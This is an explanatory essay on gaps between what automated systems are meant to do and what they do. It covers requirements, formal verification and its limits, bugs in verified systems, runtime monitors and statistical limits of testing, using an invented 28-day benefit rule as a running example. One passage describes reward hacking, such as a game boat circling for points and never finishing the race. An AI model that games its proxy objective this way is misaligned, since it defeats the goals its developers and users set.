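# Gaps between what automated systems are meant to do and what they do, and whether they can be seen before harm

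## What a specification gap is and where it opens

Software calculates tax bills, stops and restarts benefit payments, ranks job applicants and steers cars. In rule-based software, people write the rules and a program applies them to each case. In learned software, engineers choose data and a measurable target, and a training process adjusts the program until it scores well on the target. Either kind of system can follow its instructions exactly and still fail the purpose behind them. A benefit program may cut off a claimant whom the legislators meant to protect. A hiring tool may favour applicants who resemble past employees over those who would do the job well.

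A specification gap is any difference between the intent behind a system and the system's behaviour. Intent is what the people responsible for the system want it to achieve, including what they never wrote down. Behaviour is what the system does in real use. The specification is the explicit statement that a team builds or trains the system to meet. It may be a list of business rules, a requirements document, a written policy for a chatbot, or a reward function, which is a formula that scores what a learning system does. A gap may arise while someone writes the specification, while someone carries it out, or years later, when the law or the world has changed.

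The definition is deliberately broad. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes ordinary programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, from failures in which the hardware works and the software meets its specification, but the result may still be a disaster. A harmed patient or claimant has little reason to care which kind of failure caused the harm, and an investigator often cannot tell at the start.

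### Verification, validation and the right answer

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification, and the system built to it, serve the intent. In *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification means providing evidence that every "shall" statement in the requirements document holds, and validation means testing the system against the expectations of customers and users, in the intended environment and with the eventual operators where possible. The chapter warns that some systems pass verification but fail validation, and its main remedy is early and repeated contact with the people who will use them.

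Both jobs depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Testers call the source of that answer a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. A formal specification, an older version of the program, or a person working out the answer by hand can serve as one. The paper also defines an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which is always right but which nobody can know except in trivial cases. In general, no real oracle is both sound (everything it accepts is correct) and complete (it accepts everything that is correct).

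A tester who copies the expected answers from the specification can check only whether the program matches the specification. If the specification is wrong, the program and the expected answers will both be wrong, and the test will pass. Lahiri (2026) therefore holds in *Intent Formalization* that the only oracle for a specification, meaning the source for judging whether it is correct, is the user, whose intent exists only in the user's head.

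### Three levels and a formula

In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI company DeepMind published a scheme that many AI researchers have since used to describe the problem. In *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, Vika (2018) announced it as the first post of a blog on technical safety and listed three areas of work, which were specification, robustness and assurance. The scheme has three levels, which Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* with the example of a robot that has to move a mug.

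The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, which here means moving the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. It is hypothetical, because nobody writes it out in full. The design specification is what the designer puts into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and takes off points for slowness or a misplaced mug. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the robot is at work. These levels correspond to intent, specification and behaviour. If the design specification doesn't match the ideal one, the designer asked for the wrong thing, and validation should find the error. Verification deals with mismatches between the design and revealed specifications, where the system did not deliver what the designer asked for.

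The problem Ortega and Maini described in machine learning is older than the field. In *AI and safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Alexander (2018) remarked that the discrepancy between ideal and revealed specifications is not confined to machine learning or even to software, and that machine learning only adds new ways to produce it. In the same exchange, Matthew Squair credited the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson with the rule that engineers should judge safety against what people want, because the specification can always be wrong.

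Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system should do, had a more exact account by the 1990s. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, begin with the requirement, R: something that the customer wants to be true in the world. Software touches the world only at its edges, through sensors, switches, forms and payments, and the specification, S, describes what it must do there. Facts about the world, W, connect the two, and they hold whatever the software does. Success requires that

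W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by deduction from W and S together. (Jackson and Zave write E, for environment, in place of W.) Jackson insists that the deduction must need no further knowledge of the environment. If it works only with the help of some fact that everyone takes for granted, that fact belongs in W, where somebody can check it.

Jackson and Zave's worked example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot detect entries, but it can register coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Jackson and Zave therefore use three facts about the mechanism. Every entry needs a push first, a locked barrier will not move, and hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. From these facts they derive instructions that the software can carry out alone. Pushes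 must never exceed coins, and once a push has used up the last coin, the software must lock the barrier in under 760 milliseconds. If the damping wears out and a second visitor can push after half a second, that visitor may get in free even though the program has met its specification throughout, because one of the statements in W is no longer true.

The same kind of gap occurs in more serious cases. An Airbus A320 had a serious incident while landing in rain at Warsaw. *From Worlds to Machines*, by van Lamsweerde, suggests that the plane's braking logic may have falsely assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. On a film of water, a plane can move without its wheels turning. The paper's running example is a handbrake that releases itself when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. On a hot day the air conditioner also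 speeds up the engine, so the handbrake can release when the driver doesn't want to leave.

The three-level scheme has no separate place for such assumptions, which is the main reason to use the formula alongside it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses much the same structure for AI, with a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical description of acceptable effects, and a verifier that supplies a proof. The formula is also limited, because R includes only the part of the intent that somebody managed to state. Even a flawless deduction doesn't show whether R was the right thing to want.

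### One rule, five places

Suppose a statute's drafters want to stop paying a benefit to people who have moved away, so they write "the benefit stops after 28 days' absence". This example and its history below are invented, but real benefit systems have failed in comparable ways.

The drafting already leaves a gap. The sentence covers people who have moved away, but also a claimant who spends five weeks nursing a parent in the next town and then comes home. It is unclear whether the 28 days must be consecutive, and whether "stops" means a pause or an end that requires a new application. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of flawed research plans, sorts defects in written specifications into incompleteness, ambiguity and inconsistency. The sentence is both incomplete and ambiguous, and it would also be inconsistent with the rest of the statute if another section allowed carers eight weeks. *SLR-Eval*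 (2026) also lists hidden assumptions among the causes of defects, and here the drafters assumed that anyone away for a month has moved away permanently.

Next, an official turning the sentence into guidance must decide whether a hospital stay counts as absence. Jackson describes the same difficulty in airline software, where someone must decide whether a cancelled flight is a flight. Even when everyone agrees on what a word means, it will sometimes be hard to decide whether it applies. The official rules that a hospital stay counts because the patient is not at home, but nobody asked the drafters, who would have said that it doesn't.

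A programmer then has to write code that counts the days of absence. If a claimant leaves on 1 March and returns on 29 March, subtracting one date from the other gives 28 days, and the payment continues. Counting both the day of leaving and the day of return gives 29 days, and the payment stops. Neither the statute nor the guidance specifies which method to use, so the programmer chooses one, probably without noticing that there was a choice.

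Simple notation mistakes are also common at this stage. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits a benchmark whose specifications are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Of 80 flawed reference specifications, it attributes 48 to encoding pitfalls and 21 to misreading the English description. A frequent mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". The AI model Claude sorted the causes, so the split is a rough guide. In specifications that Claude itself had written, by contrast, nearly all the errors were in the meaning, and most of those were missing conditions.

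Even a program without faults can stop the wrong payment, because it acts on records. The claimant enters the departure date from memory. The clerk who should enter the return date is on holiday, so the program keeps counting days of absence. On the twenty-ninth day it stops the payment, although the claimant has been home for two weeks. In the formula, W included the assumption that the records match people's movements.

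Two years later the legislators exempt hospital patients, and nobody updates the program. Alternatively, the law stays the same but an epidemic closes the borders, and claimants who went abroad for a week cannot get back for two months. The code has not changed in either case. Van Lamsweerde notes that assumptions tend to be more volatile than other statements as the world changes, and recommends keeping the argument that links each assumption to the specifications that depend on it. When an assumption fails, maintainers can then find what to rewrite.

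### The counterparts in learned systems

In a learned system, nobody has to write the 28-day rule. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the specification is the formula that steers training. For systems that learn by trial and error, this is a reward function. For language models, it is a loss function that measures how well the generated text matches the training data. Such a formula is usually a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the goal.

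Rudner and Toner give the example of a tool that Amazon developed to rate résumés from one to five stars. Engineers trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired, so it rated applicants by how closely their résumés resembled those of past hires, while the company wanted strong candidates. The tool learned to mark down résumés with female-coded wording, such as "women's chess club captain". The engineers discovered this after several months, and it is unclear how much anyone used the ratings.

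The résumé tool did what its target rewarded, without using a trick. Researchers call it reward hacking, or specification gaming, when a system scores well on a proxy by means that defeat the goal. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as an action that the developers or users did not intend but that the evaluation function scores highly. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing video game circled a harbour for points, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finished the race.

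Training data can also leave a gap, even when the target is sound. Suppose the benefit agency trains a model on ten thousand past decisions about absence, none of which involves a hospital stay of more than 28 days. A model that cuts off benefits for long-stay patients and a model that exempts them can fit all ten thousand records equally well. Which one the agency gets depends on details of the training that nobody selected with hospitals in mind.

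Lahiri shows the same thing with the instruction "remove duplicates". Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Both programs give the same output on any list without repeats, so testing them on such lists can't tell them apart. A human developer would rely on knowledge of the field or ask which was meant, whereas a language model relies on patterns in its training data. The ambiguity is like the one about hospitals, except that in a trained model there may be no sentence that a lawyer could identify as ambiguous.

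### Whose intent?

The drafters of the 28-day rule had a clear aim, but that can't usually be assumed. If the finance ministry had wanted savings, the welfare ministry had wanted to prevent fraud, and neither had discussed hospitals, the finance ministry could say the rule was working when it cut off a patient, while the patient would call it a failure. NASA's *SWE-055*, a handbook page on checking requirements, lists getting stakeholders with different views to agree on a single version as a common difficulty. Jackson and Zave ask whether the requirement in their zoo example is about a turnstile, about admitting visitors, or about profit, in which case the developers might recommend selling the land. They answer that the customer decides, and that the developers then write down exactly which events in the world the requirement concerns.

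A gap is therefore relative to someone's intent, and anyone who alleges a gap should say whose intent they mean. Otherwise, people can mistake a disagreement about policy for a software fault, or an agency can defend a software fault as policy. Gaps are also distinct from harms. Many gaps hurt nobody, and Rudner and Toner point out that a well-specified system can do damage if its designer is malicious or indifferent.

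Sometimes people have not decided what they intend until a specific case makes them choose. Someone who wants "the shared elements from two lists" may not have considered whether a number that occurs twice in both lists should occur twice in the answer. TiCoder, a research tool that Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user about those. In a study with 15 professional developers, correct judgements of AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with the tool. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems, and the person answering the question was also the person whose intent counted. With a statute, the question about hospitals may reach a programmer who has no authority to answer it.

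### Observable, observed, and four dates

A gap can be "observable before harm" in several senses. A reader may see it by comparing the statute, the guidance and the program's code. A tester may see it when the program gives a wrong answer to a made-up case, provided the tester has an oracle that shows the answer is wrong. Or it may appear in live records, such as logs, complaints and appeals, while the harm is still small. This is a weaker sense of "before", since somebody has already missed a payment, but the agency can still act before thousands do. The five versions of the 28-day gap differ a good deal in where they would appear.

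| Where the gap opens | In texts and code | Under test | In live records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A reader asks who else the sentence covers | A trial on realistic cases includes a carer | Carers appeal |
| Interpretation | The guidance makes a choice that the statute leaves open | A long hospital stay, with an answer from outside the guidance | Hospital staff complain on behalf of patients |
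| Coding | The date arithmetic is there to read | A departure on 1 March and a return on 29 March | Disputes over a single day |
| Input data | Little to see, since the code is right | Late and missing dates, if testers think to include them | Claimants at home with an open absence on file |
| Later change | The new statute beside the old code | Old tests still pass, because their expected answers are old too | A sudden rise in stopped payments |

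Rudner and Toner make a similar distinction for learned systems. Crude failures, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug in its simulator, usually become obvious well before release. Rudner and Toner worry more about failures that become apparent only over long periods or at large scale.

A gap that can be observed may still go unnoticed. Lahiri reports a formal specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the answer to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The flaw was in two lines of text, and an automated check found it. NASA's handbook page describes a much more expensive oversight, which led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. The interface documentation called for metric units in a file used for trajectory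 models, but the data arrived in English units, in accordance with the requirements. Nobody caught the mismatch, although it was present in the documents.

Four dates help to separate these matters in a given case: when the gap entered the system, when its first sign was available, when someone responsible recognised it, and when the behaviour stopped. Suppose the benefit program goes live on 1 February with the official's ruling on hospitals built in. On 10 April a hospital social worker writes to complain. In November a manager reviews the appeal files and accepts that something is wrong, and the following March a corrected program replaces the old one. From April to November the gap is observable in the live records, but nobody with the power to act has noticed it. From November to March the agency knows about the gap but keeps stopping payments. Better testing before launch might have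 prevented the problem, but after November only a faster correction or a halt to the stoppages could help.

The date of the first sign is the hardest to determine. It depends on what counts as "observable", because a careful reader could have questioned the guidance in February, before any claimant had lost a payment. Hindsight can also distort it, because an investigator who knows the outcome will pick out the social worker's letter at once, but in April it may have been one of forty thousand. A fair date has to reflect what the staff could have distinguished from the rest of the post with the means they had.

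## What mathematical proof can settle, and which violations a monitor can catch

Some gaps can be found before a program runs, because much of what it will do follows from its text. Formal verification uses proof to work out what the program will do. Someone writes the specification and the effect of each instruction in mathematical notation, then derives the specification from those effects. Trying the program on examples is much weaker, and John McCarthy's *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985) compares it to checking a theorem by substituting numbers.

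### How a proof covers every input

Suppose a rule stops a benefit after 28 days' absence, and the programmer reads this as 28 days in a row. The program goes through a claimant's record day by day, adding one to a counter for each day of absence and resetting it to zero for each day at home. It stops the payment when the counter reaches 29. The specification is that the payment stops if and only if the record contains 29 consecutive days of absence.

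Nobody can test this on every record. The claimant is either at home or absent each day, so a single year allows 2³⁶⁵ records, a number with 110 digits. A proof covers them all with an invariant, a statement that remains true at every step. Here the invariant is that after n days the counter equals the length of the unbroken run of absence ending on day n. Before the first day, both are zero. If the invariant holds after day n and the claimant is absent the next day, the run and the counter both grow by one. If the claimant is at home, both become zero. By induction, the invariant holds for records of any length, so the counter reaches 29 on exactly those records that contain 29 absent days in a row.

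Proofs about real programs are long, and people make mistakes in them. Verification engineers therefore write them in languages such as Lean or Rocq, where a small program called a proof checker can check every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof writing an excellent job for language models. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

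The programmer added the word "consecutive" to the specification. If the drafters meant a total of 28 days in any one year, the program will keep paying people they wanted to exclude, even though the proof is valid. The specification also counts hospital patients as absent, which may not be what the drafters intended. The proof cannot expose such mistakes because it starts from the code and the specification, and neither contains what the drafters wanted.

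### Two objections from the 1980s

On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were on their way. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) argues that a proof that the system was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

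A program that acts on the world is designed using a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. A model for dosing a drug includes the patient's weight but not their taste in music. The model behind some traffic lights assumes that vehicles contain enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, so the lights can miss cyclists. Designers write both the specification and the program in terms of the model. A proof then shows that the two agree, which Smith would call "relative consistency" instead of correctness. But the machine acts on the world itself, including everything the model omits. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but Smith holds that nobody has one for how models relate to the world. Proof therefore cannot reveal failures caused by a wrong model, which Smith considers common. Simulation can't either, because it also runs on a model.

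Smith adds that a specification can miss the intent even when the model is adequate. Suppose someone wants a program that factors a number C, and specifies that it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program proved to meet this specification may return 1 and 14. If the specification is then changed to rule out 1, the next program may return −1 and −14.

James Fetzer's *Program Verification* (1988) argues that proof cannot guarantee what a computer will do. Deduction can establish the properties of abstract structures such as algorithms, but a running program is a physical cause that makes currents flow in a particular chip. Only observation can show whether the chip responds as its manual describes, so any deduction about what the computer will do must include premises about the hardware that no proof can make certain. Fetzer concludes that talk of verifying programs confuses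 algorithms with running programs, and that a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". In the benefit example, the induction shows that the counter reaches 29 provided that the machine adds one correctly at every step, which a faulty memory cell could prevent.

Fetzer's article in *Communications of the ACM* provoked an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, objecting that he had misrepresented the field and that its purpose was never to provide an absolute guarantee. Fetzer wrote in a later exchange that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The two sides disagree less than the tone suggests, since both treat a proof as conditional. A proof can settle whether the requirement (R) follows from the specification (S) and the facts about the world (W), which Jackson and Zave write as W, S ⊢ R, but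 whether those facts are true is an empirical matter.

Defenders of verification can reply that a conditional guarantee is still worth having. When its conditions hold, it rules out whole classes of error for every input, and constructing it makes people write those conditions down. Smith concedes that errors like the one with 1 and 14 often surface while someone is trying to build the proof. The Thule designers might have had to write "any large object that returns our signal is a missile", and a colleague might then have thought of the moon. But nothing in the method ensures that anyone will doubt such a sentence. Nancy Leveson, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, traces "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements, that is, to what people asked the software to do.

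### Where the bugs were in three verified systems

People can investigate how often the conditions fail. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system spreads its work over several computers, which have to keep their copies of the data consistent even when a machine crashes or a message gets lost. The team read the code and the specifications, and ran the programs while disturbing the network and the disks.

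Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the intricate protocols that keep the copies consistent, which the proofs covered. In one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence for verification.

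| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and disks | 11 | A server crashed when only part of a request arrived |
| Specification | 2 | A test in which the assertion could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted any program if the prover had crashed |

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false beliefs about networks, disks and memory. Verdi's developers had assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request. Chapar's servers applied an update twice if the network duplicated a packet, and the old update could then overwrite newer data. One crash happened inside code generated by a tool from proved code. When a server that had fallen behind by more than 500,000 requests tried to catch up, a Verdi function ran out of stack memory, which the proof had not taken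 into account. This is close to what Fetzer described, because the reasoning about the algorithm was sound but the computer's memory was finite.

One of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet. Its server carried out each request only once, even if the request was repeated, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they had set out to prove. The researchers counted the omission as a bug because applications generally expect the feature. Whether it is one depends on whose intent the specification is judged against, as with the 28-day rule.

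The results give both sides of the old dispute some support. The proved components worked, and the failures occurred where the proofs relied on unproved assumptions. But three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the team didn't search operating systems or hardware, so the study can't show how often those fail. The faulty assumptions were also relatively easy to test. Engineers can deliberately duplicate packets and interrupt disk writes, and a toolkit the team built to do this detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A benefit agency that assumes claimants will report their return home has no similar tool for testing that assumption.

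A proof must also cover the code. Raft, the protocol Verdi uses, has a formal specification, yet Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes faults in programs that implement it. Antithesis sells testing services and so has an interest in reporting such faults, but Fonseca and colleagues also found protocol bugs in unverified Raft programs.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

For a long time, only a few projects had such proofs, because each took experts years. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that proof has become practical for ordinary software.

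The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source code. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library random data to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem restated the expected result of each test as a theorem that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has over 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the proofs and that Rocq's checker accepted them for 239 test entry points. The work took a few weeks. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. It adds that Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had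 missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude also wrote patches for bugs it found, so some of the theorems concern repaired code.

The theorems hold within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory, where each program runs in a single thread and includes all its libraries in one file. The model doesn't cover interactions between threads, libraries that load at run time, or faulty hardware. A program may still crash if it calls one of the libraries in a way the fuzz tests don't cover. Claude found no proof for some entry points, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

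Some of these limits may not last. Most servers and desktop computers have x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Eight days after the announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, described a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program on Linux. Both projects verify compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Fetzer's gap between the program and the chip remains, but less software has to be trusted without proof.

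Even when proofs can be written faster, each one covers only the property it states. "It does not crash" means the same for every program, so it can be stated without knowing what a library is for. A date library could satisfy it and still count 29 days between 1 March and 29 March instead of 28. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about errors of this sort, which break the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. The faults in the 28-day rule are all of this kind, since the program runs smoothly while it stops the wrong payments.

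### Checking what the model wrote

If language models write the proofs, people still have to check that each theorem expresses what they meant. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to formalise the arguments of a cryptography paper in Lean. Most of the human work went into the definitions and theorem statements, which needed dozens of rounds of careful human review. A full cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

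Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a more automated case. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalise some of the company's own software, and a couple of short prompts yielded 16 sets of proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't show the code is correct, because the proofs are about the model and specification that the AI wrote. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in both, but the audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* supports them, since a proof checker can't detect the missing conditions that were common in Claude's specifications. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about the technique but isn't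 much reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for many different things.

One way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose and see whether it still satisfies the specification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables pieces of code at random, and tried it on three functions in IronFleet. Depending on the function, the tool needed an average of between 18 and about 8,000 attempts to find a change that let repeated requests through and still satisfied the specification. Somebody then has to judge whether the missing feature matters.

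Another way is to compare the result with a trusted reference. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, proved to follow a formal account of the language. According to OpenNET, the interpreter matched CPython, the standard implementation, on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the other 850 or so involved known edge cases. The comparison was possible because CPython already existed and programmers accept its results. A new statute has no such reference, so a lawyer can't use even a proved compiler for Catala, a language for writing legislation as code, to check whether the encoded rule is the one Parliament meant.

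### Safety, liveness and deadlines

When proof is out of reach or its assumptions are in doubt, an agency can still watch the system while it runs. A monitor is a program that reads events as they happen and raises an alarm when one breaks a rule. Only some rules suit a monitor, for reasons that the computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it.

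A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a payment being cancelled without a recorded review. If a program cancels a payment at 10.04 with no review on file, it breaks the rule at that moment, and no later review can repair the violation. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every continuation β. A monitor that observes all the relevant events can therefore detect any violation at a definite moment.

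A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "every appeal is eventually heard". Even if an appeal has waited ten years, it could still be heard tomorrow. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P. No finite record can refute such a rule, so a monitor can never detect a violation of it. A finite record can't confirm the appeals rule either, as long as new appeals may arrive.

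Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The rule "Every appeal is heard, and never before the claimant has seen the file" explicitly combines the two. A monitor can catch a hearing held too early but not one that never happens.

A rule with a deadline, such as "Every appeal is heard within 90 days", is a safety property, because once 90 days have passed without a hearing, nothing that happens later can make the run comply. The monitor needs only a clock and the date of each appeal. However, someone has to choose the number of days, and the drafters may never have considered one. The agency might also meet the deadline by holding five-minute hearings that no claimant would consider adequate.

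Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs in the verified systems made servers crash or hang. A stopped server returns no wrong answers, so it may satisfy every safety property its developers proved, and the developers of Verdi and Chapar had not tried to prove liveness. Fonseca and colleagues tested for liveness by using timeouts as deadlines. They found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, whose developers did aim to prove liveness, but IronFleet also had the fewest unverified components.

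Some rules are about how several runs compare, so a monitor that follows only one run cannot check them. For example, checking that an applicant's sex makes no difference to the rating requires knowing what the program would have done if the same form had listed a different sex. A tester can find out by submitting the form twice, changing only the sex entry, but the live record contains only the form that the applicant sent.

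### When the alarm coincides with the harm

Even the earliest possible detection can come too late. Under the rule about cancelled payments, the cancellation itself is the violation, so the alarm goes off at 10.04, just as the claimant loses the money. If the payment is due on Friday, a clerk who reads the alarm on Tuesday can restore it in time. If the cancellation takes effect at once and the rent is due, the alarm only records when the harm happened. Smith remarks that people often learn how good a model is by acting on it, provided they have "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes". Likewise, a monitor that reports violations can help prevent harm only if there is still time to correct them.

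The alternative is to check an action before it takes effect. When the program submits a request to cancel a payment, a gate checks for a recorded review. If there is none, the gate holds the request and the payment continues. The gate must receive the request before the action takes effect and be able to block it. In many systems the monitor can do neither, because it reads a log of completed events. Jackson and Zave's turnstile has a preventive check, because its software locks the barrier before another visitor can push. Software that only counted entries and rang a bell would detect an unpaid entry after the visitor was already inside.

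A monitor can also warn before a deadline passes. If an agency must hear an appeal within 90 days, an alarm at the end of day 90 can only report a breach, but a warning on day 60 leaves 30 days to arrange a hearing. Many appeals still open on day 60 would have been heard in time anyway, so warning earlier produces more false alarms and more work for the staff who sort them.

Blocking an action can do harm. A program that does nothing never cancels a payment without review, but it also never pays anyone. Holding back a cancellation protects the claimant, but holding back payments until someone reviews them could leave people without money for weeks, so a gate on payments needs a deadline for the review. Other systems, such as a plane that can't stop in flight, may have no harmless way to wait for a review.

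The gate also depends on its rule and its records. It checks for a recorded review, but a clerk can record one without opening the file. Even a conscientious reviewer may approve cancelling a patient's payment if the official guidance still counts a hospital stay as absence. The gate will then allow the cancellation without raising an alarm, and the patient will lose the payment.

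## How much a clean test record can show

Most systems go into use without a proof that they work as intended, and the people responsible for them rely on tests. A benefit agency might run its program on 3,000 claims, compare every decision with the correct one and find no mistakes. This is evidence that mistakes are rare, and a short calculation shows how rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose the program decides a fraction p of all claims wrongly. A claim picked at random gets the right decision with probability 1 − p, and n claims picked independently all get it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually rule out any p for which that luck has a probability below 5%, so the largest p they cannot rule out satisfies

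(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the agency then decides a million claims, 1,000 wrong decisions would still be compatible with its test record. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one wrong decision in a million would take three million clean tests.

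Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that no patient in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. If 30 of the benefit agency's 3,000 test claims involve a long hospital stay, the bound for long-stay patients is 3/30, or 10%. If only one claim in 2,000 involves such a stay, a program that wrongly cuts off every long-stay patient still has a 22% chance of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests.

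### A billion hours

Some aircraft systems have to meet far stricter targets. An often-quoted one is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do not consider this unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, and by the rule of three, testing would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets the target.

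In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined several ways to shorten the testing needed to see a failure. Running many copies at once doesn't shorten it enough. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, ten copies running continuously would take 114,155 years on average to produce one failure. Ten thousand copies would take 114 years.

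Engineers who repair a program after each failure might also try to predict its future reliability from how much it has improved. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but that the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

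Hardware engineers can build a reliable system from mediocre parts by installing several and using the majority output. This works less well for separately written programs, because they tend to fail on the same inputs. If three programs each failed on one input in a million, and failed independently, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Separate teams may also rely on the same faulty source. Two teams that work from the official's guidance on absence will both cut off the hospital patient.

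Testing can't establish independence at these levels either. If the versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no shared failure. Engineers who took that clean record as evidence of independence could underestimate the failure rate several hundredfold.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive few inputs. Such a system has few chances to fail, and testers may be able to run through years of its inputs quickly. A flight-control program, by contrast, receives at least ten inputs a second. The table gives their estimates of the testing needed to reach one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

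| Inputs the system receives | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

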